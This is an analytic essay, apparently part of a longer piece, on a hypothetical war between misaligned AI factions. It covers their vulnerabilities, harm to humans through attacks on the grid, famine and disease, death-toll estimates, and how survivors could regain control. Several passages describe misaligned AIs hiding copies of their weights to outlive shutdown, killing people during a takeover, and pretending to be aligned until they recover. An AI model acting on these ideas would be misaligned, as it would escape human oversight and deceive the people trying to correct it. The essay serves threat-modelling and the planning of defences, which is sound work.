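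These attacks show that a few drones can put a data centre out of use for more than half a year, partly because it cannot move. Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that data centres "have an address". A drone costs a tiny fraction of what it can destroy, and two AI factions could presumably each build many thousands.

But the attacks barely weakened Amazon. Most of the affected customers were working again from other regions, using backups or data they had managed to copy out. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. It could wait before rebuilding in a war zone, so six months is not a good estimate of how fast a desperate faction could repair a site.

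An enemy trying to exhaust a faction would have to repeat this success at most of the faction's sites, faster than the faction could repair them, and against defences built to stop such attacks. Nobody has tried anything on that scale. The Gulf sites were also ordinary cloud facilities. Shutting down a campus the size of New Carlisle, with its many separate buildings, would take more than one or two drones.

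### Why a faction could outlive its hardware

Amazon's customers recovered because they had copies elsewhere, and an AI faction could likewise keep copies of its weights. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2 terabytes and fit on a drive the size of a pocketbook. A faction could leave copies in hundreds of ordinary offices, and its enemies could never be sure they had found them all.

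Running the model takes few chips. Each of Lablup's servers has eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece, or about 1.5 terabytes in all, so two servers could hold and run the whole 2-terabyte model. A faction that began with a million chips and lost all but 16 could still reason, write software and talk to people who might help it. But it could run very few copies of the model, and it would have no obvious way to defend the two servers.

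Such a faction would be exhausted but not destroyed. A defeated human army that has lost its officers takes years to train new ones, whereas the 16-chip faction would still have everything its model had learned and would mainly need more hardware. Surviving this way takes preparation, however. In the Gulf attacks, customers who had kept their data in only one place lost it. A faction trying to hide its weights from its rival could make the same mistake by keeping too few copies.

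Damage would also disrupt a faction's training of new models much sooner than its use of existing ones. Copies of a finished model can run on separate servers, so a strike on one server does not stop the rest. Training a new model usually requires all the chips to work in step, and a fault in one halts the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on 100,000 chips took about 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, the chips would do useful work only 44 per cent of the time.

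Salpekar and colleagues avoided much of this by dividing the chips into groups that can drop out and rejoin while the others continue. This cut the interruption to 3 minutes and raised the useful time to 80 per cent. A faction under attack would lose chips far more often than Meta does, so it might have to stop training its successors while it could still run its drones and plan its defence. A long war might therefore slow the factions' improvement before it weakened them much on the battlefield.

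### Machines that still need people

People now do most of the physical work that keeps AI going. They run the power plants, replace failed drives and deliver spare parts. Making chips takes far more people than running them. A large data centre may have only a few hundred permanent staff, while TSMC employs more than 80,000 people and ASML more than 40,000, and both depend on thousands of suppliers. A faction that captured a few thousand technicians and power workers might keep its existing chips running for years, but it could not make advanced chips with so few people.

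In a 2025 study of whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, RAND, an American research institute, examined this dependence. The study's lead author, Michael Vermeer, sets out the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate, and concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and a way to carry on without human support.

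Human support matters to an AI because its first attack would not kill everyone. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they heard of it. The AI would have to hunt down the survivors after most of the people who maintained its machines were dead. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team's view that by then the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down". AI Impacts, a research group, calls killing all humans suicide for an AI that still depends on a grid run by people.

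The machines' dependence on people protects those people less in a war between two AI factions. Each faction could gain by killing the other's workers, so most power engineers could die even if neither faction wanted human extinction. A disease that one faction released against the other's workers could also spread to its own and ruin both factions. The machines would then stop, but many of the people who might have used the opportunity to regain control would be dead.

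Some also argue that a small remnant could survive without any workers. A human-level AI running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, would not need a grid. It could send the robots to collect more chips and panels from abandoned buildings, and build more robots from scrap. The usual objection is that robots and solar equipment are products of the industrial economy and would break down within weeks or months without it.

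The chip records suggest that the remnant could find replacement chips, because chips last for years and the ruins would contain millions of them. Solar panels commonly work for decades. It is less certain that the remnant could keep its two robots working. Students have built remote-controlled robots that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, but a robot that can cook may be unable to replace its own worn-out motors. The remnant would have to manage that before both robots failed. A faction with thousands of robots and a warehouse of spare parts would have a much better chance.

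### Machines that could do without people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes testing whether a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. This is a stricter test than whether a remnant could live on scrap, and passing it would require a fully self-sufficient machine industry. In January 2026, Cotra thought AI could plausibly reach this point within five to ten years.

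In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that AI might never stop needing humans. The two disagree about how quickly robots will improve and how much tacit knowledge matters. Tacit knowledge is skill that people pick up on the job and never write down, such as how an experienced technician fixes a faulty lithography machine. If chip-making depends heavily on such skill, an AI could read every manual and still fail to run a factory. AIs might learn it by practice, as people do, but they would first need access to factories and control of robots inside them.

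A data centre that ran for a year with robots doing every repair would be a useful sign of progress. A chip factory that did the same would be much stronger evidence. A robot factory that made its own replacement parts would matter more to a faction that had lost its suppliers.

If a faction still needs human workers, its enemies can weaken it by killing, scattering or winning them over, and the workers themselves can refuse to work. Some of its data centres might then stop running even though they are undamaged. A self-sufficient faction has no human workers to lose, so an enemy would have to destroy its robots and factories as well as its computers.

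Many scenarios will fall between the two, with robots that can maintain data centres and power plants but can't make advanced chips. If such a faction lost no more chips to fighting, and Meta's failure rates held for ten years, it would still have about 72 per cent of its chips at the newer rate and 39 per cent at the older one. That decline would be much too slow to help people who had to act within a year or two.

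## What people would lose

People could lose more than the AIs would in a war between AI factions, even if no faction wanted to harm people. Christiano warned in 2023 that warring AIs would have a reason to take people's resources.

### Why a few days could matter

Christiano first considered AIs that have taken over the world and are not fighting each other. He guessed that killing everyone would increase the resources they could eventually use by between a billionth and a trillionth. Keeping the Earth fit for people while industry expanded might delay them by about a month, which would make almost no difference to AIs that expected to settle other galaxies. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could outweigh gains that small.

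Even a short delay to avoid harming people may cause an AI with a close rival to lose. As an invented example, suppose two equally strong factions double in strength every month, and one loses three days of growth to keeping its factories from poisoning local rivers. It then has 93 per cent of the other's strength. Under Lanchester's square law, the faction that didn't delay would win with about 36 per cent of its force left.

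Christiano thought that warring AIs might therefore build as fast as they could, whatever this did to the climate. They could also take a great deal of electricity from people. In 2024 data centres of all kinds used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and homes, hospitals, farms and other industry used nearly all the rest. A faction that had lost its power stations but kept its chips could restart the chips by cutting off the electricity to a few cities.

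He also expected weaker AIs to kill many people during a takeover, because they might have to carry out threats to make people back down, or might have no other way to control them. A faction worn down by fighting would be easier to challenge, but by this reasoning it would also be less able to control people without killing them.

The resource argument applies best to a long war between close rivals, which is also the kind most likely to exhaust them. If one faction won within hours, as Soares's view suggests, a few days of extra growth would come too late to matter.

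### An environment only machines can survive

Humans need oxygen, clean water, complicated food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) argues from this difference that most possible future states of the Earth would kill everyone. If an AI changed the whole planet and nobody could stop it, people would probably die unless its makers had taken great care to prevent that. The paper compares the result to conditions on a planet picked at random.

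Critch and Krueger apply the argument to a war between two AI systems that leaves an environment people can't survive. Neither system has to be able to do this alone. They treat the two as one dangerous system because the harm comes from their interaction, and suggest that other AIs might detect such a conflict early and enforce peace.

A conflict can make an AI deadly even if the AI itself doesn't change. If the conflict destroys people's resources or their ability to coordinate, they may no longer survive something they could have coped with before. For example, fumes from a new factory that might only be a nuisance in a town with a hospital and regular food deliveries could kill people in a town that has neither.

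The comparison with a random planet probably overstates the danger from a war. The fighting would start on a habitable Earth, and changing an atmosphere takes a vast amount of industry. Critch and Krueger say they are not predicting these outcomes. But the factions would have no reason of their own to keep the air breathable, and they would have time to build that industry during a long war.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans according to who intends to kill them: nobody, states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. None of its five stories depicts a war between rival misaligned AIs, although three involve large wars.

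In one scenario, countries give fleets of drones fixed rules for retaliation. Each response sets off a larger one, and the machines can go on fighting even as the people they defend die out. In another, robotics companies fight their governments, and a desperate company releases a disease while keeping the vaccine to bargain with. The bargaining fails and most people die. In a third, two AIs work together and win a war with the help of human supporters. The AIs kill the survivors once robots can run the economy.

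The story in which nobody intends to kill resembles Christiano's resource argument, except that there is no war. In this story, machines outbid farmers for farmland, solar panels replace crops, and people starve.

Critch and Tsimerman present these stories as possible but don't estimate how likely they are. In four of the five, machines already need few or no human workers before most people die, so the stories are a better guide to self-sufficient factions than to ones that still rely on human technicians.

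### Shared power, water and transport

People and data centres often depend on the same grid, and an attack on it can also stop water and sewage systems. During the 1991 Gulf War, American-led bombing shut down most of Iraq's power stations. Water treatment plants and sewage pumps stopped, and waterborne diseases spread. The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte estimated that the war directly killed about 3,500 Iraqi civilians and that worse health conditions killed about 111,000 people afterwards. The larger figure is uncertain because sanctions and a failed uprising also did harm that year, and later surveys cast doubt on some of the data about child deaths in Iraq in the 1990s.

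Ukraine shows what a country can withstand when it has skilled repair crews and outside help. Russia began its campaign against Ukraine's grid in October 2022, and by the following April crews had repaired enough for the country to export electricity again. Between March and May 2024, Russia knocked out more than 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to about half of the previous winter's peak demand. In January 2026, an attack left about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv, roughly half the city's total, without heating.

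Helme (2026) reports in *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* that Ukraine's plans for getting through the winter were only 47 per cent complete by September 2026. Ukraine faced a 300-megawatt power shortage and was trying to protect heat, water and railways, but its new locomotives would not arrive before 2027. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*, President Zelensky counted 76 Russian attacks on electricity, oil and gas sites in one week in October. He said a single night's attacks then cut off at least 550,000 families.

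Repairs to Ukraine's power grid have become harder to finish because repeat strikes hit equipment before crews have mended it (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter*). EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* reports that many damaged power stations will stay offline until at least the summer of 2027. In the same article, the head of DTEK, a large Ukrainian energy company, says attacks on power lines and substations can cut supply even while the plants are generating. Singh (2026), in *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*, warns that the strikes also threaten heating and water.

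Four years of these attacks have caused great hardship in Ukraine but no famine or large epidemic. Neighbouring countries have sold it electricity and sent spare transformers, and food deliveries have continued. Puerto Rico had similar help after Hurricane Maria cut power to the whole island in 2017. Restoring power everywhere took about eleven months, and the official estimate of excess deaths is 2,975, or about 0.1 per cent of the population.

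In a world war between AI factions, there might be no undamaged neighbour to send transformers. The factions might also have no reason to let repair crews work, unless they needed the same power lines. Data centres with their own gas turbines could keep running while the towns around them had no water, so a faction that relied on such data centres could attack the grid without doing itself much harm.

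### Skills that people may already have lost

Repairs to Ukraine's power grid depend on engineers who know it well. A country that had let AI run its grid for ten years might have far fewer such engineers when a war between AI factions began. Critch and Krueger call this human enfeeblement, meaning people grow physically or mentally weaker because machines do more for them. They worry that people would then mismanage dangerous technologies they had inherited. They also describe a gradual displacement in which people lose economic importance, and with it bargaining power.

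Some early evidence suggests that skills fade quickly. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had become used to AI help with colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent before they started using AI. The researchers compared different periods, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

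Losing the skills to work without AI would do more harm in a war, because the AI that people relied on might be fighting, damaged or under a hostile faction's control. The harm would depend on how much work people had handed over to AI by then. Retired engineers, paper manuals and regular practice without AI would all help.

### Growing food without industry

Modern farms need diesel, fertiliser, pesticides and pumped water. In 2024 Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated what would happen to maize, rice, soybean and wheat yields if a global catastrophe destroyed the infrastructure that supplies these inputs. Average yields would fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining stocks, and by 35 to 48 per cent once the stocks ran out. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia would lose up to 75 per cent. Most African countries would lose less because their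 farms already use fewer industrial inputs.

Losing nearly half the harvest need not mean that half of all people starve. A little over half of the world's crop calories now go directly to people, and most of the rest feeds animals. If people ate the animals' share, the reduced harvest could supply roughly as many calories as they now eat from crops. David Denkenberger and other researchers have argued that if people also wasted less food and planted more land, the world could in principle feed everyone after losing its industry.

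Getting the food to people would be harder than growing it. Most of the surplus comes from a few regions, and distant cities rely on trucks, trains and ships to receive it. Governments would also have to ration food and slaughter much of the livestock within months, during a war and perhaps without working telephones. In past wars, failures of transport and government often contributed as much to famines behind the lines as poor harvests did.

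Some well-known estimates are much gloomier but are based on little evidence. At a congressional hearing in 2008, a congressman quoted a novel in which 90 per cent of Americans die within a year of losing electricity. He asked the chairman of a government commission on electromagnetic attacks whether this was realistic. The chairman replied that it was in the correct range, but admitted that nobody had experienced such a loss.

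### Famine after a nuclear war

Soot from burning cities could reduce harvests even in countries outside the war. If the soot rises above the rain clouds, it can stay up for years, spread around the world and block sunlight. In the worst case, this causes a nuclear winter. *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) simulated how six nuclear wars, five between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and Russia, would affect crops, fish and livestock.

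| Soot, in millions of tonnes | Nuclear weapons used | People killed directly | People without enough food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and that each gives as many of its people as possible just enough to live on. In every case, hunger threatens far more people than the explosions kill. Three or four years after the largest war, crops supply about 90 per cent fewer calories. Xia and colleagues found that wasting less food would help only a little.

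The smallest war is much less dangerous to most countries. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) used the famine estimates to adjust its skin-cancer forecasts. The adjustment made little difference with 5 million tonnes of soot, because many countries could still feed most of their people. It cut the projected change in skin-cancer deaths by 94 per cent with 150 million tonnes, because most of the people in the forecast would already have starved.

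Scientists disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to affect the climate. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated a war with 100 weapons and concluded that most of the soot would stay too low to cool the world much. Alan Robock, who helped produce the famine estimates, and others objected that the simulated suburb contained too little fuel.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that since the 1980s scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly expected nuclear war to cause severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross suspects the laboratories of protecting the case for a nuclear first strike. That suspicion is a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but it does not show that their simulations are wrong. A United Nations panel expects to report on the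 question in 2027.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not settle the dispute. Its committee ran no models and concluded that uncertainty grows at each step, from the choice of targets to how food markets respond. Modern cities may burn differently from those of the 1940s, and nobody knows how well firefighters would cope. The committee also thought countries were more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them. The largest war it proposed for future studies involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the worst case above.

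How much a nuclear war between AI factions would cool the world depends on what they target. The soot that causes the cooling comes mainly from burning cities, and the largest AI data centres are often on open land outside them, where there is less to burn. A nuclear attack on those sites alone might cool the world very little. But many chip factories, ports and power stations are in or near cities, and a faction that wanted to deprive its rival of human workers would target the cities themselves.

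### Which attacks would hurt people more

The table gives a rough judgement of who would suffer more from each kind of attack, assuming the factions can maintain their own machines.

| Kind of attack | Effect on machines | Effect on people | Who loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into a faction's computers | Loss or capture of compute | Small, unless people rely on the same computers | Machines |
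| Bombing of data centres and chip factories | Loss of hardware that is slow to replace | Mostly local | Machines |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Damage to electronics and power supply | Loss of everything that needs electricity | Machines at first, people later |
| Attacks on the shared grid | Small for sites with their own power | Loss of water, heating and hospitals | People |
| Attacks on ports, railways and fuel | Shortage of spare parts over months | Shortage of food and medicine within weeks | People |
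| Engineered disease | None | Illness and death | People |
| Soot from burning cities | Less solar power | Failed harvests | People |
| Pollution or seizure of farmland | Little or none | Hunger and illness | People |

Most rows list attacks that would hurt people more than the factions, but the factions would not necessarily choose those attacks. A faction wants to weaken its rival, and a disease does nothing to a rival made of chips and robots. Two self-sufficient factions might concentrate on the attacks in the first three rows, and most of the harm to people would then come from lost electricity and from whatever the factions took or polluted.

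If the factions still needed human workers, each would have more reason to use disease or hunger against the other's workers, though a disease could also spread to its own. People would be in the most danger if a faction that no longer needed workers fought one that did. The faction without workers could release a disease at no risk to itself, and every death among the other side's technicians would help it.

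### Two estimates of the death toll

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. Greenblatt guesses that, on average, about half of the people then alive would die, and that the chance of human extinction within 300 years is about 25 per cent. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

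Greenblatt's estimate has three parts. He gives a 15 per cent chance that industrial growth causes extinction by making the Earth unlivable, and about a 4 per cent chance that AIs cause extinction because they actively want people dead. If industry does not kill everyone, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Together these give the 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases about 35 per cent of people die, which brings the average death toll to roughly half of all people.

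Greenblatt agrees with Christiano that a small motive to spare people would usually be enough. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have one, and about a 20 per cent chance that even then it would fail to protect people from industrial growth. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and works. It could fail, for example, if several AIs were racing to build industry, couldn't coordinate, and would each lose a substantial share of resources by keeping people alive.

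A war between factions is close to that case. If it raised the chance of failure from 20 to 60 per cent (an invented figure), the chance that a small motive would protect people would fall from about 70 to 34 per cent. Greenblatt adds that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from killing on a huge scale, for example with a pandemic. Failed attempts to take power could also kill many people. He gives no separate estimate for a war, but his reasoning implies a higher death toll than his average.

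In a 2026 reply, Levin, another writer on AI, thinks intermediate outcomes are much less likely. He gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligent AI kills fewer than 1 per cent of people, and a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or keeps only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, which leaves 8 per cent for everything in between. These figures include futures in which AI never takes over. If AI does take over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die on average, while Greenblatt expects 50 per cent.

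Levin doubts that people would let expanding industry kill them without resisting. He thinks they would either stop the AI early or force it to remove them as a threat. He also argues that societies tend to hold up until their defences fail and then suffer enormous losses all at once, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals or an army protecting civilians collapses. He compares the result to fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board.

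The airliner comparison works less well for a war between AI factions. Levin is thinking of one superintelligence that becomes far stronger than it needs to be to kill everyone, whereas factions of similar strength would spend most of their effort fighting each other. Wars between people commonly kill an intermediate share of a population, as the Second World War did in Poland. A war that exhausted the factions could end the same way, with a large part of humanity dead and no faction strong enough to kill the rest. If one faction won while still strong, Levin's all-or-nothing pattern would be more plausible.

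### Why many people might live through it

People are spread over almost all of the world's land, and many need little technology to stay alive. About 700 million have no electricity at home, and farms smaller than two hectares grow roughly a third of the world's food. If a war killed 90 per cent of humanity, more than 800 million people would remain, about as many as were alive in 1750. Nobody had electricity then, but far more people knew how to farm without it than do now.

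Some places would also suffer much less than others. Even in the largest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues simulated, Australia and New Zealand could grow enough to feed their own people. Distance would offer less protection against a disease that travellers spread before anyone notices it, or against factories that pollute the air everywhere.

A faction might also protect people because they are useful. Greenblatt mentions that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies for a time. If several factions needed technicians, soldiers or access to factories, they might compete for people's help by offering food and safety, much as Britain and France once competed for Native American allies. The protection would last only while the faction needed that help.

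These replies make extinction seem less likely, but they don't make it seem much more likely that people would regain control. New Zealand, for example, closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and makes no advanced chips. Villages that could feed themselves through a long war have few of the engineers, weapons and computers needed to take over whatever the factions left.

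## What taking back control would require

To regain control after a war between AI factions, the surviving humans would have to find out that the factions were weak and where they remained, then restore food, power and communication. They would also have to secure the remaining chips and factories, stop surviving copies of the AIs from running, keep the peace among themselves and avoid building the same kind of system again. An aligned AI that survived the war might do much of this for them, if they could tell that it was aligned.

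### Finding out that the factions are weak

A faction that stops fighting may be exhausted or may be saving its strength. The German army retreating through Poland in 1944 was still strong enough to crush the Warsaw Uprising.

Even a working government can struggle to identify its enemy. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. If China was responsible, the players saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks, but they could not pursue both responses.

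A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories. Many thought it might by then be nearly impossible to respond effectively. The exercises lasted only two hours each and tested opinions, not real defences. But the players had an intact government and intelligence services, which the survivors of a long war might not have.

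Human survivors would have some advantages in finding the AIs' hardware. Large data centres are hard to hide, and people living nearby would notice whether the cooling fans were running. The factions would also have spent the war looking for each other's hardware, and a losing faction might share what it knew. People could become fairly confident that a faction's big sites were no longer running, but they could not rule out a few servers in an ordinary office.

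### Restarting essential services

Engineers can restart a dead power grid quickly if its equipment is sound. Spain restored almost all of its supply within a day of its blackout in April 2025, using hydroelectric stations and power lines from France and Morocco. But its engineers could trust their instruments and telephone one another.

After a war between AI factions, hostile software might still be running in the controls of pumps, substations and railways. Many players in RAND's exercises feared that such an attack could fatally compromise current systems, and they wanted secure communications and backups for critical infrastructure. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries should make resilience a core part of their AI strategy. A waterworks that staff can still run by hand would be more useful to survivors than a modern plant that only software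 can operate.

Restoring the grid could also revive a faction, because electricity that reaches a hospital can reach any chips on the same network. Engineers could reconnect one district at a time and check what was drawing power in each. That would be slower, and people without water or heating would press the engineers to hurry.

Communication has a similar problem. Radio works without the internet, but an AI can imitate a voice, so people guarding a grain store would need a way to verify who had sent an order to open it. Survivors might have to rely on couriers and on people who already knew each other, which would make it hard to coordinate across a continent.

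### Holding the chips and factories

People could stop a faction from using a data centre without understanding how it works. A small group that controlled the power supply could keep a large site shut down, provided the faction had too few drones and robots left to retake it. Chip factories would also be easy to keep idle if they still needed thousands of skilled workers.

The smaller sites are harder to deal with, because survivors who held all the largest known data centres could still lack control of most of the world's AI chips. Robots and vehicles are even more scattered. The players in Smith and colleagues' game wanted to shut down only the dangerous machines, but doubted that the US government could do it. They would have needed help from the manufacturers, some of them foreign. Those companies might no longer exist after a war.

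Survivors could destroy the chips instead of guarding them. That would be safer, but they would lose computers that might help them restore medicine and industry, or run an aligned AI. A group that destroyed its own chips would also worry about neighbours who had kept theirs.

### Keeping surviving copies from running

The best-known study of how to stop an AI that has already spread around the world, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three drastic measures. Vermeer chose them because they could have global reach and the United States could in theory take them alone and at short notice.

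| Measure | Likely effect on the AI | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Highly uncertain | Massive damage to infrastructure and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet | Might slow its spread and coordination, but unlikely to work fully | Severe disruption of essential services |
| Releasing specialised AI tools against it | Perhaps the most promising, but speculative | Less direct damage, but people might lose control of the tools |

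Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective, that countries should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. The paper is preliminary and leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which survivors would mainly depend on. The factions they faced would already have lost much of their hardware, whereas Vermeer considered an AI at full strength. But the survivors would also be more vulnerable to collateral damage, since an electromagnetic pulse that destroyed the last working transformers might kill more people than the remnant of a faction could.

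Switching everything off may not be enough. In an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, the players unplugged AI servers worldwide and still lost. Locking everything down took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off the AIs that might have competed with it.

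Finding every copy is probably unrealistic. Suppose a faction has hidden 200 copies of its weights and survivors have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one. They would have only about a 13 per cent chance of finding all 200. Survivors would do better to make sure that any copy they missed could not get enough chips to become dangerous. That means keeping track of chips and electricity for as long as the weights might exist, which could be decades.

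Preparation would make regaining control easier. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and that governments protect model weights better. An up-to-date register of chips, kept on paper in several countries, would help survivors even if the government that compiled it had collapsed.

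### Keeping the peace and not rebuilding the danger

Groups of survivors could start fighting each other as soon as the common enemy looked beaten. Each would want food, fuel and land, and a captured data centre could give one group a decisive advantage over the rest. If two groups each held a data centre, both would be safest if neither were turned on, but each group might fear that the other would secretly turn on its own. A losing group might restart a faction's AI and ask it for help, as Native leaders invited Europeans into their local wars.

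A fresh memory of the war would help people agree. So would having few working chip factories, because inspectors from several groups could watch them much more easily than today's whole industry. The agreement would have to include groups that had been enemies before the war. Players in RAND's game faced this problem when they had to decide whether China was an attacker or a partner.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers what governments would need to stop AI from advancing worldwide, or to restrict only the dangerous kinds. It advises them to consider whether a halt is politically viable, preserves AI's benefits and can be reversed once AI is safe. After a ruinous war, something like a halt would already be in place, because few people could make advanced chips. The pressure to end it would grow as society recovered. A region short of doctors and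 engineers would have strong reasons to run whatever AI it could find, and the people who understood why the old systems had become misaligned might be dead.

Most signs that recovery was failing would also have an innocent explanation:

| Step | Sign that it may be failing | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the factions' strength | Drones appear in an area that scouts had called clear | Leftover machines following old orders |
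| Restoring services | Pumps or switches operate without a command | Damaged wiring |
| Holding chips and factories | Guards count fewer chips than the records list | Looting, or poor records |
| Keeping copies from running | A district uses more electricity than anyone can explain | Broken meters, or households tapping the line |
| Keeping the peace | A group turns inspectors away | Fear of spies or disease |
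| Not rebuilding the danger | Engineers ask for more chips than their stated project needs | Spare parts for unreliable machines |

If survivors treated every such sign as an attack, they would soon be fighting each other, and a faction could encourage this. But if they ignored all the signs, they might not notice a faction recovering until it was too strong to stop.

### Help from an aligned AI

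An aligned AI that survived the war could search for hidden hardware, repair damaged control systems and plan food deliveries much faster than people could. It would also have to fight, and theorists disagree about whether it could fight as effectively as an AI that did not care about people.

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) explains the case for assuming that, for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much. People would need aligned AI to carry it out. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, and an extra move never hurts.

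Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, had used this idea to argue that people could keep their share of the future. If 99 groups of people and one misaligned AI start with equal resources and are equally good at gaining influence, each should end up with about a hundredth of the influence, so people keep about 99 per cent. If the argument also holds at the end of a war, an aligned AI with more chips than an exhausted faction should usually win.

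Taylor assumes that whatever one side loses, another gains. But a war can leave both sides worse off. An aligned AI may also have to give in to an opponent's threats to harm people, which it could not credibly make itself, as in the AI Futures Project scenario.

An aligned AI would also have to spend some of its strength protecting people. Suppose two misaligned factions with strengths of 100 and 95 fight to the end under Lanchester's square law. The winner has about 31 left. An aligned AI that stayed out of the war with a strength of 40 could then beat the winner and keep about 25. But if it had to use a quarter of its force to guard towns and farms, it would have only 30 for the fight, and it would narrowly lose. (All these strengths are invented.)

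Christiano was optimistic that in the worst case an aligned AI could put people "on ice" until the fighting was over. If that were possible, the AI would be free to fight, but the people on ice would have to trust it completely to wake them up.

Copying an AI's strategy also wouldn't always help people. If a misaligned AI's best plan is to kill nearly everyone in one surprise attack, the equivalent plan for people is to destroy that AI first, which they can do only if they know it exists. A long war would at least reveal who the hostile factions were.

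In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that an AI that lets people correct it must defer to them even when they are wrong, and that a misaligned rival could exploit their mistakes. For example, people might order an aligned AI to defend the capital when it would do better to save a chip factory. Christiano replied that people could ask the AI to gain resources and keep those resources under human control, leaving the method to the AI instead of giving it narrow instructions. Dai suspected him of using a broad idea of people's wishes when arguing that AI could compete and a narrow one when arguing that it was safe. This dispute matters more in war, because faster decisions leave people less time to check them.

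An aligned AI might also be less advanced when the war began. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that if the strongest AI could cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit buildings with sensors and air filters against diseases the strongest one spread. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly rival could prepare such defences, but doubted that one would exist in time. He expected alignment to add more than three months to a company's work, and thought that even a six-month lag would probably be fatal. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied that new infrastructure takes years to build, so a six-month lag might not matter. A war that exhausted the leading factions could let an aligned AI catch up.

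### Telling an aligned AI from a pretender

A misaligned AI that needed people's help would behave much like an aligned one, at least until it recovered. Survivors could learn more by asking it to do something that would set back a misaligned AI's goals.

Suppose, with invented figures, that survivors think an AI has a 20 per cent chance of being aligned, and it restores the water supply. An aligned AI would do that 95 per cent of the time, but one pretending to be aligned to win their trust might do it 80 per cent of the time, so the chance that it is aligned rises only to about 23 per cent. Suppose they instead ask it to hand over its weapons and let them control its power supply. If an aligned AI would agree 95 per cent of the time and a pretender only 10 per cent, agreement would raise the chance to about 70 per cent.

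Such a test would be unreliable. An AI pretending to be aligned might agree if it had another data centre that nobody knew about, and an aligned AI might refuse if giving up its weapons would leave a nearby town undefended. Even if an AI passed, people could be only 70 per cent confident that it was on their side, which is a weak basis for a government.

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Davidson suggested another test. Human experts and an AI would separately list the 50 most promising ways to defend people. If the experts thought of something good that the AI had left out, the AI might be holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree about what an omission meant. He compared them to members of the public who want an AI company to give up power but can't tell whether its half-measures are sinister or merely disappointing. After a war there would be fewer experts to make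 such a list, and more people would badly want the AI's help.

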